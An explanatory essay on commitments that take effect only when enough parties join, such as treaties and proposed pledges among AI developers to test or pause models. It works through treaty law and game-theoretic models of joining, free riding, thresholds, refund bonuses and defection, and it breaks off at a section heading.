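# Commitments that start only when enough parties join, and whether they survive defection

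## What a commitment with a participation threshold is

A commitment with a participation threshold is a promise that binds nobody until enough parties have made it. Suppose five AI developers are considering a promise to submit new models to joint testing before release, and the promise takes effect only when all five have signed. If only four sign, they may go on releasing models as before. Once the fifth signs, all five must submit their new models for testing.

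Environmental treaties have used participation thresholds for decades, because a country that cuts pollution alone bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. Demand for something similar in AI is newer. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that by the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone.

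### The parts of the promise

A *participation trigger* is the rule that delays such a promise until enough parties join. Economists and treaty scholars call it a *minimum participation rule*. The *threshold* is the level of participation it requires, and *activation* is the moment when participation reaches the threshold and the obligations begin. International lawyers use the term *entry into force*. InforMEA's *Environmental Governance*, a glossary entry on environmental treaties, defines this as the time when an agreement becomes legally binding on the states that have consented to it.

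Besides the trigger, the five developers have to specify which models count as new, who runs the tests, and what a developer owes after a bad result, precisely enough that a breach would be clear. They also have to choose a type of threshold. A head count would start the promise when any four of the five have signed. A weighted share would start it when the signatories together own, say, 80 percent of the computing power for training large models. A list of named parties would start it once particular companies have joined. Drafters often combine these. According to IPAM's *Entry into force*, the Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 parties that together accounted for an estimated 55 percent of global emissions had joined. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge by individuals that would bind its signers to stop work on more capable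 models once at least N employees from each *frontier developer* (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) have signed. Its tentative list has seven such developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

With a head count of four, the testing promise could start without the largest developer. Naming that developer as a required party prevents this but gives it a veto. If a treaty doesn't specify a threshold, Article 24 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the most demanding one, requiring every state that negotiated the treaty to consent before it takes effect.

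Somebody also has to announce that participation has reached the threshold. Treaties usually give this job to a depositary, the state or organization that keeps the documents and counts the ratifications. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty's rules on the depositary and entry into force apply as soon as the negotiators adopt the text, so the rules for counting apply before the obligation does. Companies have no depositary unless they appoint one. After activation, someone has to monitor whether members run the tests.

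The last element is the exit rule, which sets how a member may leave and with how much notice. A *release clause* frees members if participation falls, a rival stays outside or another member breaks the terms. In a treaty, a threshold alone does not free members in this way. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties drops below the number needed to bring it into force, unless its own terms provide otherwise. If the five developers were states and two of them left lawfully, the other three would still have to do the testing.

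### Participation triggers and danger triggers

A second kind of conditional promise has a *danger trigger*, which starts an obligation when a risk or capability appears in a model, regardless of who else has joined. These promises are commonly called if-then commitments, and Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment gives their early history. If a model reaches a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay release or development until they are. Karnofsky's example is a model that can walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

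Companies first published policies of this type in late 2023. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. By the time of his paper, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had fairly detailed versions, and sixteen companies had announced they would write one.

A developer under a danger trigger must provide the protections it promised even if every rival ignores the danger, and it may lose heavily as a result. Under a participation trigger, a developer owes nothing until every required party has signed, however dangerous its model is. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, recommends danger triggers where people disagree about how large a risk is, so that companies commit to act if warning signs appear. It recommends participation triggers where a step would be burdensome and ineffective for one company alone. Companies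 can then commit to take the step if they are assured that all other frontier developers will take it too.

In practice the types mix. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary policies may include an "escape clause" that lets a developer stop complying if an actor outside the policy comes close to building more capable models. This adds a release clause to a danger trigger, so the commitment also depends on what rivals do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, combines the types more deliberately. When a model fails a set of safety evaluations, its developer pauses certain work. The other participants learn of the dangerous capability and pause related work too, until the model meets safety conditions. If this scheme also had a participation threshold, the five developers would have to pause only after all five had signed and a model had then failed. That order makes some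 sense, because each company would accept the duty to stop before anyone knew whose model would cause the stop.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Whether such a promise lasts depends a good deal on what each party would gain by breaking it. Game theorists use two small games to show how this gain can differ. In both, two developers, A and B, each either test their models or skip the tests. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

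| Prisoner's dilemma | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A skips | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B tests, A gets 5 by skipping and 4 by testing. If B skips, A gets 3 by skipping and 0 by testing. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 3 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) is the payoff for joint cooperation, P (punishment) is the payoff for joint defection, and S (sucker) is the payoff for cooperating alone.

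| Assurance game | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A skips | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The only change in the payoffs is that a developer that skips while its rival tests now gets 3 instead of 5. This is the assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If A is sure what B will do, A does best to do the same. Both testing and both skipping are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. The developers may miss the better outcome, in which both test, because each doubts that the other will test. With these payoffs, A should test only if it thinks the chance that B tests is above three in four. At even odds, A expects 2 from testing and is certain of 3 from skipping.

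A participation trigger removes the zero payoff from both tables, because no party has to test alone while signatures are missing. In the assurance game, that is nearly all the parties need. Once both have signed and expect each other to comply, the agreement is *self-enforcing*: each member prefers to keep it without an outside authority compelling it. In the prisoner's dilemma, every party may sign, but the payoff of 5 remains, so each member still gains by *defection* after activation. Defection covers both breaking the obligation while still a member and leaving in order to gain over those who keep it. The parties then need a way to detect the breach and a penalty that lowers the defector's payoff by more than one point.

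With more than two parties, some can also stay out. If three of the five developers were enough for activation, the remaining two might decline to sign and still benefit from the public trust that the others' testing earns. Each would be a *free rider*, a party that benefits from the others' restraint without sharing the burden. A *pivotal member* is one whose absence would leave participation below the threshold, so when all five must sign, each of them is pivotal. *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of the 2001 assessment by the UN climate panel (IPCC), explains that while a treaty is two or more countries short of the required number, joining brings a country neither burden nor benefit, but the accession that completes the number brings every obligation into force.

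Some outsiders do more harm than free riders. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a foul dealer, whose defection leaves the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Pettit's example is one party that stays armed while the rest disarm. A company that races ahead while four rivals pause might be a foul dealer, which gives the four a reason to insist on a threshold that includes it.

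Writers on AI disagree about which table applies. Axios calls the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls that reading central to the case for racing, and rejects it. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, because war and loss of control threaten the winner too. (Read with the row player's payoff first, their printed table makes cooperation best whatever the rival does. Their prose describes the assurance game, so the off-diagonal entries seem to have been swapped.) *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI systems, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. On that view, five developers would find it easier to keep a promise to test than a promise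 to pause.

In the formal models, the case for mutual restraint depends on the size of the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always play safe earn 59 each over a whole race, and two who never do earn 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint safety therefore earns more once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent, but each player is still tempted to cut corners because the unsafe move earns more in every round. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at moderate risk both racing and mutual restraint are, and at high risk always racing no longer is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, find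 a similar sequence for two rival states as the perceived harm from losing control rises, plus a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Each of these models assumes a value or range for the danger rather than measuring it. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on expert surveys. The models still agree on the pattern, which implies that the same five companies could sign a promise while they fear the technology, in something close to an assurance game, and a year later be in a prisoner's dilemma with the promise's wording unchanged, because the fear has faded or the prize has grown.

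### Joining, activation, and holding under temptation

It helps to divide a commitment into three stages. During joining, parties sign, and the promise requires little of them yet. At activation, the promise becomes binding. Holding under temptation is the period after that, when members can see what they would gain by leaving or cheating. The Vienna Convention calls a state that has consented to a treaty a "contracting State", whether or not the treaty is in force, and calls a state for which the treaty is in force a "party". A long list of contracting states is evidence about joining, but only weak evidence that those states would stay and comply when tempted not to.

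A *contested trigger* is a dispute over whether participation met the threshold, whether a member defected or whether the commitment is legally valid.

Disputes over how to count signatories can decide whether the commitment takes effect. If two of the five developers merge, for example, it may be unclear whether one signature counts for both. The researchers' pledge has a similar problem. Its organizers would have to authenticate work email addresses and remove people who leave their company, and its author sees no risk-free way to authenticate the addresses.

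When parties dispute a breach, they have to settle whether a member did what it promised and, if not, whether the failure was serious enough to free the rest. For treaties, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, as reprinted by the Asian-African legal organization AALCO, limits "material breach" to an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The facts may be harder to settle than the definition. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide internal capabilities until deployment, since a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can respond. If a dangerous capability triggers the commitment, parties can also dispute whether a model has reached it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* concedes that people could argue about this for current models, but holds that developers should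 pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

A state may challenge a treaty's legal validity by pleading error or fraud. It may also plead a violation of its own law on treaty-making, but under Article 46 of the Convention, only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A state loses most of these objections if it learns the facts and continues to act as though the treaty were valid. The Convention does not cover promises between companies, whose validity depends on national contract law and competition law.

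The outcome of one of these disputes can affect another. If the threshold requires all five developers to join, a ruling that one developer's signature was void could mean that the promise never took effect for anyone. If the agreement has a release clause, a finding that one member cheated may free the other four. A member that wants to leave therefore has a motive to start such a dispute.

### What each kind of evidence can show

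Researchers can use game theory to work out when a promise would hold, given what each party stands to gain, but they cannot use it to find out what those gains are. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, use a three-stage model to explain why countries with a reason to free-ride would bind themselves with a minimum participation rule. In laboratory experiments, researchers observe real people's choices instead of assuming how they would behave. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), ran experiments because almost all environmental treaties set a minimum number of ratifications, but researchers knew little about whether the rule helps. However, laboratory stakes are small, and the experimenter usually counts who has joined, so disputes over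 whether the threshold has been met seldom arise.

Treaties provide evidence from states that carry real burdens for decades. But states choose which treaties to sign, and good compliance may only mean that a treaty required little. The IPCC also observes that treaties usually end up with more parties than the minimum, so there are few cases in which a member knew that its own exit would break the threshold. Under the National Popular Vote compact, US states would award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once states with a majority of electors have joined. Until the compact takes effect, it can show how states join and how legal challenges proceed during a long wait, but not whether members would keep to it afterward. Mass pledges show how many people will sign when signing does not yet require anything of them, but organizers can rarely check what the signers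 do later.

The conduct of AI developers is the most directly relevant evidence but also the most limited, because it covers only a handful of companies over a few years and relies heavily on their own accounts. Legal and technical analysis can establish what a court could enforce or an inspector could detect, but not whether a government or a company board would let the inspector in, which is a political question.

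## Why a threshold makes parties willing to join

Suppose five identical parties, such as states or companies, can each hold back from some risky activity. A party that holds back loses 8 but gives each of the five, itself included, a benefit of 3. Its restraint therefore creates 15 in total benefits, more than the 8 it loses, so the group does best when all five hold back. If k parties join a commitment to hold back, each member gets 3k − 8 and each outsider gets 3k.

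| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | −2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| 5 | 7 | – | 35 |

Without a threshold, nobody joins. Joining raises a party's benefit by 3 and costs it 8, so it loses 5 whatever the others do. Even if the other four are members, a party gets 12 by staying out and 7 by joining. This is a five-player prisoner's dilemma, and everyone ends up with 0.

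Suppose instead that no party owes anything until three have signed. A party that sees two signatures gets 1 if it signs and 0 if it refuses, so it signs. A party that sees three signatures gets 4 if it signs and 9 if it stays out, so it stays out. Exactly three therefore join. Members get 1 each, outsiders get 9 each, and the total is 21. The third signatory gives up the same 8 as before, but its signature now triggers restraint by all three members, which is worth 9 to it. A threshold of two would fail because restraint by two members is worth only 6 to each of them, less than the 8 each gives up.

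With a threshold of five, all five join and get 7 each, for a total of 35. Signing is also *weakly dominant*, meaning it never leaves a party worse off than refusing and sometimes leaves it better off. If the other four sign, the fifth gets 7 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of the four refuses, the fifth gets 0 either way. Signing is not weakly dominant with a threshold of three, because if three others sign, a party that also signs ends up 5 worse off than if it had refused.

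*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) gives the general result for identical players who care only about their own payoffs. If a member gains more from the restraint of the threshold number than it gives up by restraining itself, then in any equilibrium where players don't decide at random, either exactly that number join or the agreement never starts. The model includes an institution that forces members to contribute, so it explains joining but leaves open whether the five would stay if free to leave.

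### Why nobody may sign

Nobody signing is also an equilibrium under either threshold, because one signature alone would not start the commitment, so no party gains by adding it. With a threshold of five, any combination of three or fewer signatures is stable for the same reason. There are therefore 26 equilibria in which the commitment does not start and one in which it does.

Gerber and colleagues argue that these failures are fragile. A party that refuses would do equally well by signing, because a signature commits it to nothing until enough others sign. If we keep only the equilibria in which every party has a single best choice, exactly the threshold number join.

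That argument depends on signing being free, and in practice it seldom is. A government may have to fight for ratification, and a company has to pay lawyers and answer to investors. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of townspeople who must walk to the town hall to volunteer. If the walk takes any effort, a person who expects the others to stay home has a reason to stay home too, so if everyone expects this, no one goes. In the five-party example, suppose signing costs 1 whether or not the agreement starts. With a threshold of five, a party signs only if it thinks the chance that all four others will sign is above one in seven. If it treats their decisions as independent and equally likely, each has to be at least 61 percent likely to sign.

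With a threshold of three, the parties also have to settle which three will sign, a problem they avoid with a threshold of five because everyone must sign. There are ten possible trios, and every party would rather be one of the two outsiders. If they can't agree on roles, in one equilibrium each party signs with a probability of about 22 percent. Participation then reaches three only about 7 percent of the time, and each party can expect about 0.3, compared with an average of 4.2 if some trio were certain to form.

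Gerber and colleagues also model people who resent earning less than others, using a standard formula that subtracts a fraction of the average gap from a person's payoff. With five parties and a threshold of three, each of the three members earns 8 less than each of the two outsiders. Averaged over the four other parties, that gap is 4, while a member gains only 1 from the agreement. A party that gives the gap a weight above 0.25 would therefore prefer no agreement. Under a threshold of five, there are no outsiders and so no gap.

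### How the parties choose the threshold

In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice model a game in which countries choose the threshold, which we have so far taken as given. In the first stage, countries set the number of members the treaty needs to take effect. In the second, each decides whether to sign. In the third, they set policies, such as how much pollution to cut. When choosing the threshold, each country anticipates how it would affect the later stages.

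Li, Fujita and Zhang (2024) use the same first-stage procedure in *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule*. One country proposes a threshold, all countries vote, and a single veto defeats the proposal. A country is sure to accept if its worst possible payoff under the threshold is at least as high as its best possible payoff without one. Among the thresholds that pass, the countries choose the one with the highest expected payoff, because none of them knows yet whether it will be a member or a free rider.

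In the five-party example, thresholds of three, four and five all pass because their worst payoffs, 1, 4 and 7 respectively, are better than the 0 everyone gets without a threshold. A party with an equal chance of every role expects 4.2 from a threshold of three, 5.6 from four and 7 from five, so all five parties would vote to require full participation.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice nevertheless find an equilibrium in which only some countries join. The survey by Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011), in *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, lists their work among studies of identical countries, in which every country usually joins. The two descriptions are compatible because the outcome depends on how benefits grow with membership. According to Gerber and colleagues, the original paper derives conditions on payoffs under which countries choose different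 thresholds, including unanimity.

With a small change to the example, the parties could prefer a partial agreement. The first four members each still give everyone 3, but the fifth now adds only 1 for everyone, perhaps because the other four have already removed most of the danger. Full participation then gives each party 5. A threshold of four gives each member 4 and the outsider 12, an average of 5.6, so a party that doesn't yet know its role would vote for four. This also explains the surprising result that all countries may accept a threshold even though some of them don't intend to sign. A country that stays out gets 12 if the agreement starts and 0 if it never does.

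Real parties usually have some idea of their role before they vote, and that changes the bargaining. Under the original payoffs, a party that is confident it can stay outside prefers a threshold of four, which would give it 12, to a threshold of five, which would give it 7. It could propose an agreement that names the other four as the required members and threaten to veto anything else. If the four believe the threat, they will accept, because accepting gives them 4 each and refusing gives them 0. The total payoff then falls from 35 to 28.

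Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, find similar outcomes when countries differ. Requiring every country to join would be efficient, but a country with some bargaining power may use it to negotiate a threshold that lets it free-ride. According to Li and colleagues, the paper's threshold is based on the total pollution cuts that members would have made without a treaty, rather than the number of members, so countries that would do more on their own count for more.

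In the five-party example, whoever can make a believable final offer has the bargaining power. If the other four could make one, they would demand full participation, and the fifth would accept 7 rather than get nothing. Among AI developers, a company that expects to win a race, or that doubts the danger, could probably threaten to walk away more convincingly than one that is frightened and behind. A low threshold in a finished agreement may therefore be a concession to a party that never planned to join, which would make it weak evidence of how many members the task requires.

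Majority voting would remove the veto over the threshold, but countries may still not settle on one. In *Flexible Integration*, Harstad studies countries that differ and are uncertain about the costs and benefits of a shared project. According to Wangler and colleagues' summary of his voting result, there may be no threshold that a majority prefers to every alternative. In that case, some majority would want to replace whichever threshold the countries picked.

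### Paying parties to sign

A second way to deal with doubt about whether others will join is to pay signatories if the agreement fails to start. The idea comes from research on *assurance contracts*, which are pledges of money or work that take effect only if enough people participate. Crowdfunding sites use assurance contracts when they charge backers only if a campaign reaches its goal.

Tabarrok explains such contracts with the example of a flood. A town will stay dry only if enough people help to build a dike six feet high. In his example, a person who works on a dike that the others abandon loses 100. If the others build it, that person gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying home. Even in a town where nobody would free-ride, the risk of wasted effort would stop people from helping if they didn't know this about each other.

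If the mayor promises that work will begin only when enough people turn up, he removes that risk but not the 50 saved by staying home. If he requires everyone, universal work becomes an equilibrium, but so does universal idleness, along with a great many partial failures. For 25 people Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria. (His count includes the 25 cases in which a single person refuses. Those aren't equilibria, since the holdout would gain by joining, but removing them hardly alters the total.)

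His remedy is the *dominant assurance contract*, also known as a refund bonus. An entrepreneur offers a contract to N people and sets a threshold K. If fewer than K accept, the entrepreneur pays F to each person who accepted. If K or more accept, each of them pays a price S, and the entrepreneur supplies a good worth V to each of the N people. A person who refuses gets nothing if the contract fails and V if it succeeds.

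When the threshold is the whole group, accepting is the better choice whatever the others do, as long as V is more than S and F is more than zero. A person who refuses gets 0, while a person who accepts gets V − S if everyone else accepts and F if anyone else refuses. When K is smaller than N, the contract still rules out universal refusal, because someone who expects failure would accept to collect the bonus F. However, exactly K people accept and the rest free-ride, so the bonus doesn't reduce free riding.

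In the five-party example, a funder could promise 1 to each signatory if fewer than five parties sign. Each party would then get 7 by signing if all the others sign and 1 if they don't, but 0 by refusing either way. All five therefore sign, and the funder pays nothing. Tabarrok compares this to a guarantee on bank deposits, which can prevent a bank run and so never has to pay out. The bonus only has to exceed the cost of signing, which may be far less than the 8 that restraint costs.

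The funder has to pay more if only the people themselves know how much they value the good. In Tabarrok's second model, each person's value is a private random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The entrepreneur sets the threshold close to the number of people he expects to accept, because people whose own acceptance may decide the result cannot count on getting the good without contributing. For a large group and a good that costs nothing to supply, the most profitable contract has a threshold of about half the group, offers a bonus roughly as large as the price, and fails half the time. A funder who wanted the agreement rather than a profit could offer better terms, but would still have to be ready to pay.

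In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok writes that refund bonuses have worked in his laboratory experiments. *Better Crowdfunding*, a co-written paper listed in *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*, attributes failed campaigns largely to poor coordination under the standard contract. The bonuses do cost money, and according to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, funders end up paying about 33 percent of the time in practice. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, questions whether such contracts can raise large sums, since it is usually hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum.

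A bonus also makes a signature weaker evidence that a party wants the agreement. Suppose one of the five gains only 1 from each member's restraint, so full participation would leave it 3 worse off. If it thinks the chance of activation is below one in four, it should still sign in the hope of collecting the bonus.

The signatories can't fund the bonus alone, because paying themselves would leave them no better off. For a promise among AI developers, the natural funder would be a government or a foundation that wants the promise to take effect. For a promise among states, it would have to be a rich country, a group of them or an international fund. Tabarrok assumes an enforceable contract and likens the bonus to a lottery prize, which the organizer has to pay. No court could reliably compel a government in the same way, so the funder would do better to place the money with a neutral holder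 before signing opens. A required party could also fund the bonus itself. If the fifth party promised 1 to each of the other four and then refused to sign, it would owe them 4, which gives it one more reason to sign. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok suggests that this kind of contract could pay for bridges and harbors, but allows that navies and armies may need different institutions.

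A group doesn't need this kind of bonus to stop free riding if it can keep outsiders from using what it provides. Anyone who refuses to join then loses access, and Tabarrok shows that accepting his contract is the best choice at any threshold. A pool of shared computing power could work this way, because its operators can admit only members. But when a company pauses, everyone gains safety, and the group cannot exclude those who refused to join.

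In Li and colleagues' model of payment for success, some rich countries become "supporters", which pay the rest to join a treaty but don't join it themselves. The threshold applies to the supporters, so nobody pays until enough of them have committed. In the five-party example, two supporters could pay the other three parties 5 each, exactly what a member would save by dropping out. Each supporter would pay 7.5 and receive 9 in benefits, a net gain of 1.5. A lone supporter would have to pay four members 20 in total for a benefit of 12, so it needs a partner, which a threshold of two guarantees. In the simulations, the more countries differ in how much they value the benefit, the fewer supporters the scheme needs and the larger the treaty becomes. The model assumes that supporters pay what they promised to protect their reputations.

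### The price of a high threshold

In the basic example, a threshold of five gives the highest total, the fairest division and no free riders. It also makes every party pivotal, so one party that opposes the commitment can keep the other four at 0 by never signing.

Even a party that wants the agreement can get something in return for signing, as Russia did with the Kyoto climate treaty. If four have signed and the threshold is five, the last signature is worth 7 to each of them, so the fifth party can demand up to 28 from them in addition to its own gain of 7. With a threshold of four, the last signatory can demand at most 12 from the three before it, and with a threshold of three, at most 2 from the two before it. Lower thresholds also let the signatories turn to someone else if one party asks too much.

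The payment itself only moves money between parties. The bargaining does more harm, because the parties don't know one another's limits. A party whose consent is essential can reject a decent offer to show that it needs a better one. If the others could go ahead without it, the same refusal might leave it with nothing. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) model this difference and find that unanimity leads to tougher bargaining and longer delay than majority rule. The proposer may even prefer an offer that has a real chance of failing. For a pause in AI development, a long delay could use up much of the time the pause was meant to provide.

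A high threshold can also fail because a party that wants to join is unable to. Wangler and colleagues cite a 1993 model by Black, Levi and de Meza in which requiring every country to join can be a mistake when nobody is sure who will manage to. If each of the five wants to sign but has a one-in-four chance of being turned down by its parliament or board, a threshold of five takes effect only 24 percent of the time, and the expected total is 8.3. A threshold of four takes effect 63 percent of the time, for an expected total of 19.4. Every party still has a reason to seek approval, because its signature has a good chance of completing the four. If the risk of rejection is only one in ten, the threshold of five does better. Under a threshold of four, each party would then rather leave the job to the other four, and the expected total is 18.4, compared with 20.7 under a threshold of five.

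As a compromise, a rule can require everyone to join in the first round and accept fewer in a second round if that fails. Gerber and colleagues find that this fallback weakens the first round. A party that expects a second round with a threshold of four can refuse in the first and hope to be the one left out, so that it receives 12 instead of 7. Full participation in the first round is still a possible outcome in their model, but if we exclude equilibria in which every party is indifferent at some stage, only the smaller second-round agreement remains.

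A veto can also persuade a party to join. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* studies committees whose members cooperate voluntarily, and concludes that when nobody can enforce a committee's decisions, some groups may need a veto before they will cooperate. The finding concerns votes inside an organization, not the rule that starts an agreement, but a state or company that fears others will outvote it later may well demand a veto before it signs.

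In Harstad's model, the best mechanism among those that treat all countries alike combines a minimum below which the project does not start with a second threshold that makes participation mandatory. Leaving countries free to stay out works better when they differ greatly and when one country's participation has little effect on the others. For a pause in AI development, the large differences among companies and states favor voluntary participation, but each one's conduct affects all the rest, which favors making participation mandatory. Harstad was writing about the European Union, which has institutions that can make a rule mandatory for its members. Rival AI developers could use his second threshold only if a government imposed it on them.

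## Whether members stay once leaving pays

Suppose all five parties have signed, the commitment has started, and each gets 7. If they are free to leave, one party can stop holding back while the other four continue, and it then gets 12 instead of 7.

The other four could threaten to dissolve the agreement if anyone leaves, which would cut the leaver's payoff to 0. But once a party has left, each of the four gets 4 by carrying on and 0 by dissolving it. A party that expects them to follow their own interests won't believe the threat.

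| Members before the departure | Payoff for staying | Payoff for leaving | What the remaining members do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 12 | Continue, with 4 each |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | Continue, with 1 each |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Stop, because continuing would give them −2 each |

After the first departure, a second member can raise its payoff from 4 to 9 by leaving too, and the remaining three still do better by continuing than by stopping. If one of those three left, the last two would stop and everyone would get 0, so all three stay. The agreement shrinks from five members with a total payoff of 35 to three members with a total of 21 across all five parties. Even a party that foresees the second departure gains by leaving first, because it ends up with 9 instead of 7.

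### Why stable agreements tend to be small or shallow

Economists call an agreement stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The group of three is stable, since an outsider that joined would get 4 instead of 9. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no third party can enforce. In one model, the treaty's membership and terms are determined together, while in the other, countries interact indefinitely and can renegotiate after a breach. Both models imply that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

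In 2001 the IPCC applied this reasoning to participation thresholds. The panel concluded that, in the vast majority of cases, the threat to do nothing if too few countries take part is not credible. It suggested that a threshold may help countries coordinate without giving them much incentive to join.

Drafters can write the threat into the treaty. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the example of a plant protection agreement among 22 countries in Southeast Asia and the Pacific, which terminates automatically if membership falls too low. But the remaining parties can still make a new agreement. If the five-party commitment ended when one member left, the other four could sign a replacement the next day with a threshold of four. The clause would deter a member from leaving only if the replacement took a long time to negotiate.

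*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) generalizes the problem using payoffs of the same form as the five-party example. If z parties hold back, each of them gets dz − c and everyone else gets bz. In the example, b and d are both 3 and c is 8. Full cooperation among N parties lasts only if, after one defects, the other N − 1 would do no better as a group by continuing to hold back than by all stopping. With the example's values, this means 3(N − 1) must be no more than 8, so N can be at most three.

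He also finds that the larger the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation, the less they gain from it in total. If each party's restraint gave everyone 1.7 instead of 3, each of the five would get 0.5 when all held back. If one left, the other four would each lose 1.2 by carrying on, so they would stop, and the leaver would get 0. All five would therefore stay, but their agreement would be worth only 2.5 in total. At a benefit of 3, full cooperation would be worth 35, but the larger benefit also leads four members to carry on without the fifth.

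AI development could break this pattern, because one company that keeps racing may undo most of the safety that the others' restraint provides. Suppose that restraint by four parties is worth 12 to each of them if the fifth is idle, but only 6 if it is racing. If the fifth left to race, the other four would lose 2 each by holding back, so they would stop. A party that knew this would stay, because it would get 7 by staying and 0 by leaving. Five members could therefore keep a very valuable agreement, but only because any departure would restart the race for everyone.

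Some scholars doubt that punishment matters this much. Barrett discusses Chayes and Chayes, who argue that states keep treaties mainly because of a norm of compliance, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who reply that compliance is high because states avoid treaties that require much of them. To test the first view, Barrett assumes that every member complies fully. If each party's cost of cooperating doesn't depend on how many others take part, this assumption leaves the limit on membership unchanged. A norm of compliance applies only to the treaties a state belongs to, and the state remains free not to belong. An AI developer could likewise meet every obligation until its notice period ended and then leave lawfully.

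In Barrett's model, a treaty that deters members from leaving also deters them from cheating, because a member that cheats can do no more harm than one that has left. This assumes that the other members notice the cheating. A party that leaves has to tell the others, but one that cheats can keep collecting the benefits of membership until someone finds out.

### Repeated rounds and slow detection

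A party that expects to deal with the same four partners for years has more to lose by defecting. Suppose the five parties make their choice again every month. Let δ (delta) be the value today of one unit of payoff received a month later. If δ is 0.9, a party values a payoff of 10 next month at 9 now. δ may be lower for a company short of cash, a government facing an election, or any party that thinks the arrangement could soon collapse for some other reason.

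Suppose that any breach ends cooperation for good. A member that always stays gets 7 a round, worth 7/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. A member that breaches gets 12 once and 0 afterward. Staying is at least as good as breaching when 7/(1 − δ) is at least 12, or when δ is at least 5/12, about 0.42. Most governments and companies are probably more patient than that.

If detection takes L rounds, a member that cheats collects 12 in each of them. A member then does at least as well by staying if δ^L is at least 5/12. This requires a δ of at least about 0.80 if detection takes four rounds, and about 0.93 if it takes twelve. With monthly rounds, a member that can hide its cheating for a year gains by cheating even if it discounts the future by only 8 percent a month.

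These conditions assume that the other four really would stop cooperating. Each of them would stop if it expected the other three to stop, because a party that restrains itself alone loses 5. This is enough for the "folk theorems" of game theory, which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation with threats that each player would individually carry out. Barrett objects that diplomats can meet after a breach and agree on something better for all of them. In the example, the four would agree to keep cooperating and get 4 each. A defector that expects this will expect 12 in every round, so no value of δ makes it stay.

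He also considers a milder punishment in which the defector makes amends by holding back for a round while the others do not. With five parties, the defector would get −5 and the others 3 each. But the others would get 7 each if they forgave the defector at once, so they would be tempted to skip the punishment. With three parties, forgiving would give them only 1 each, so they would prefer to punish.

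### A decisive prize

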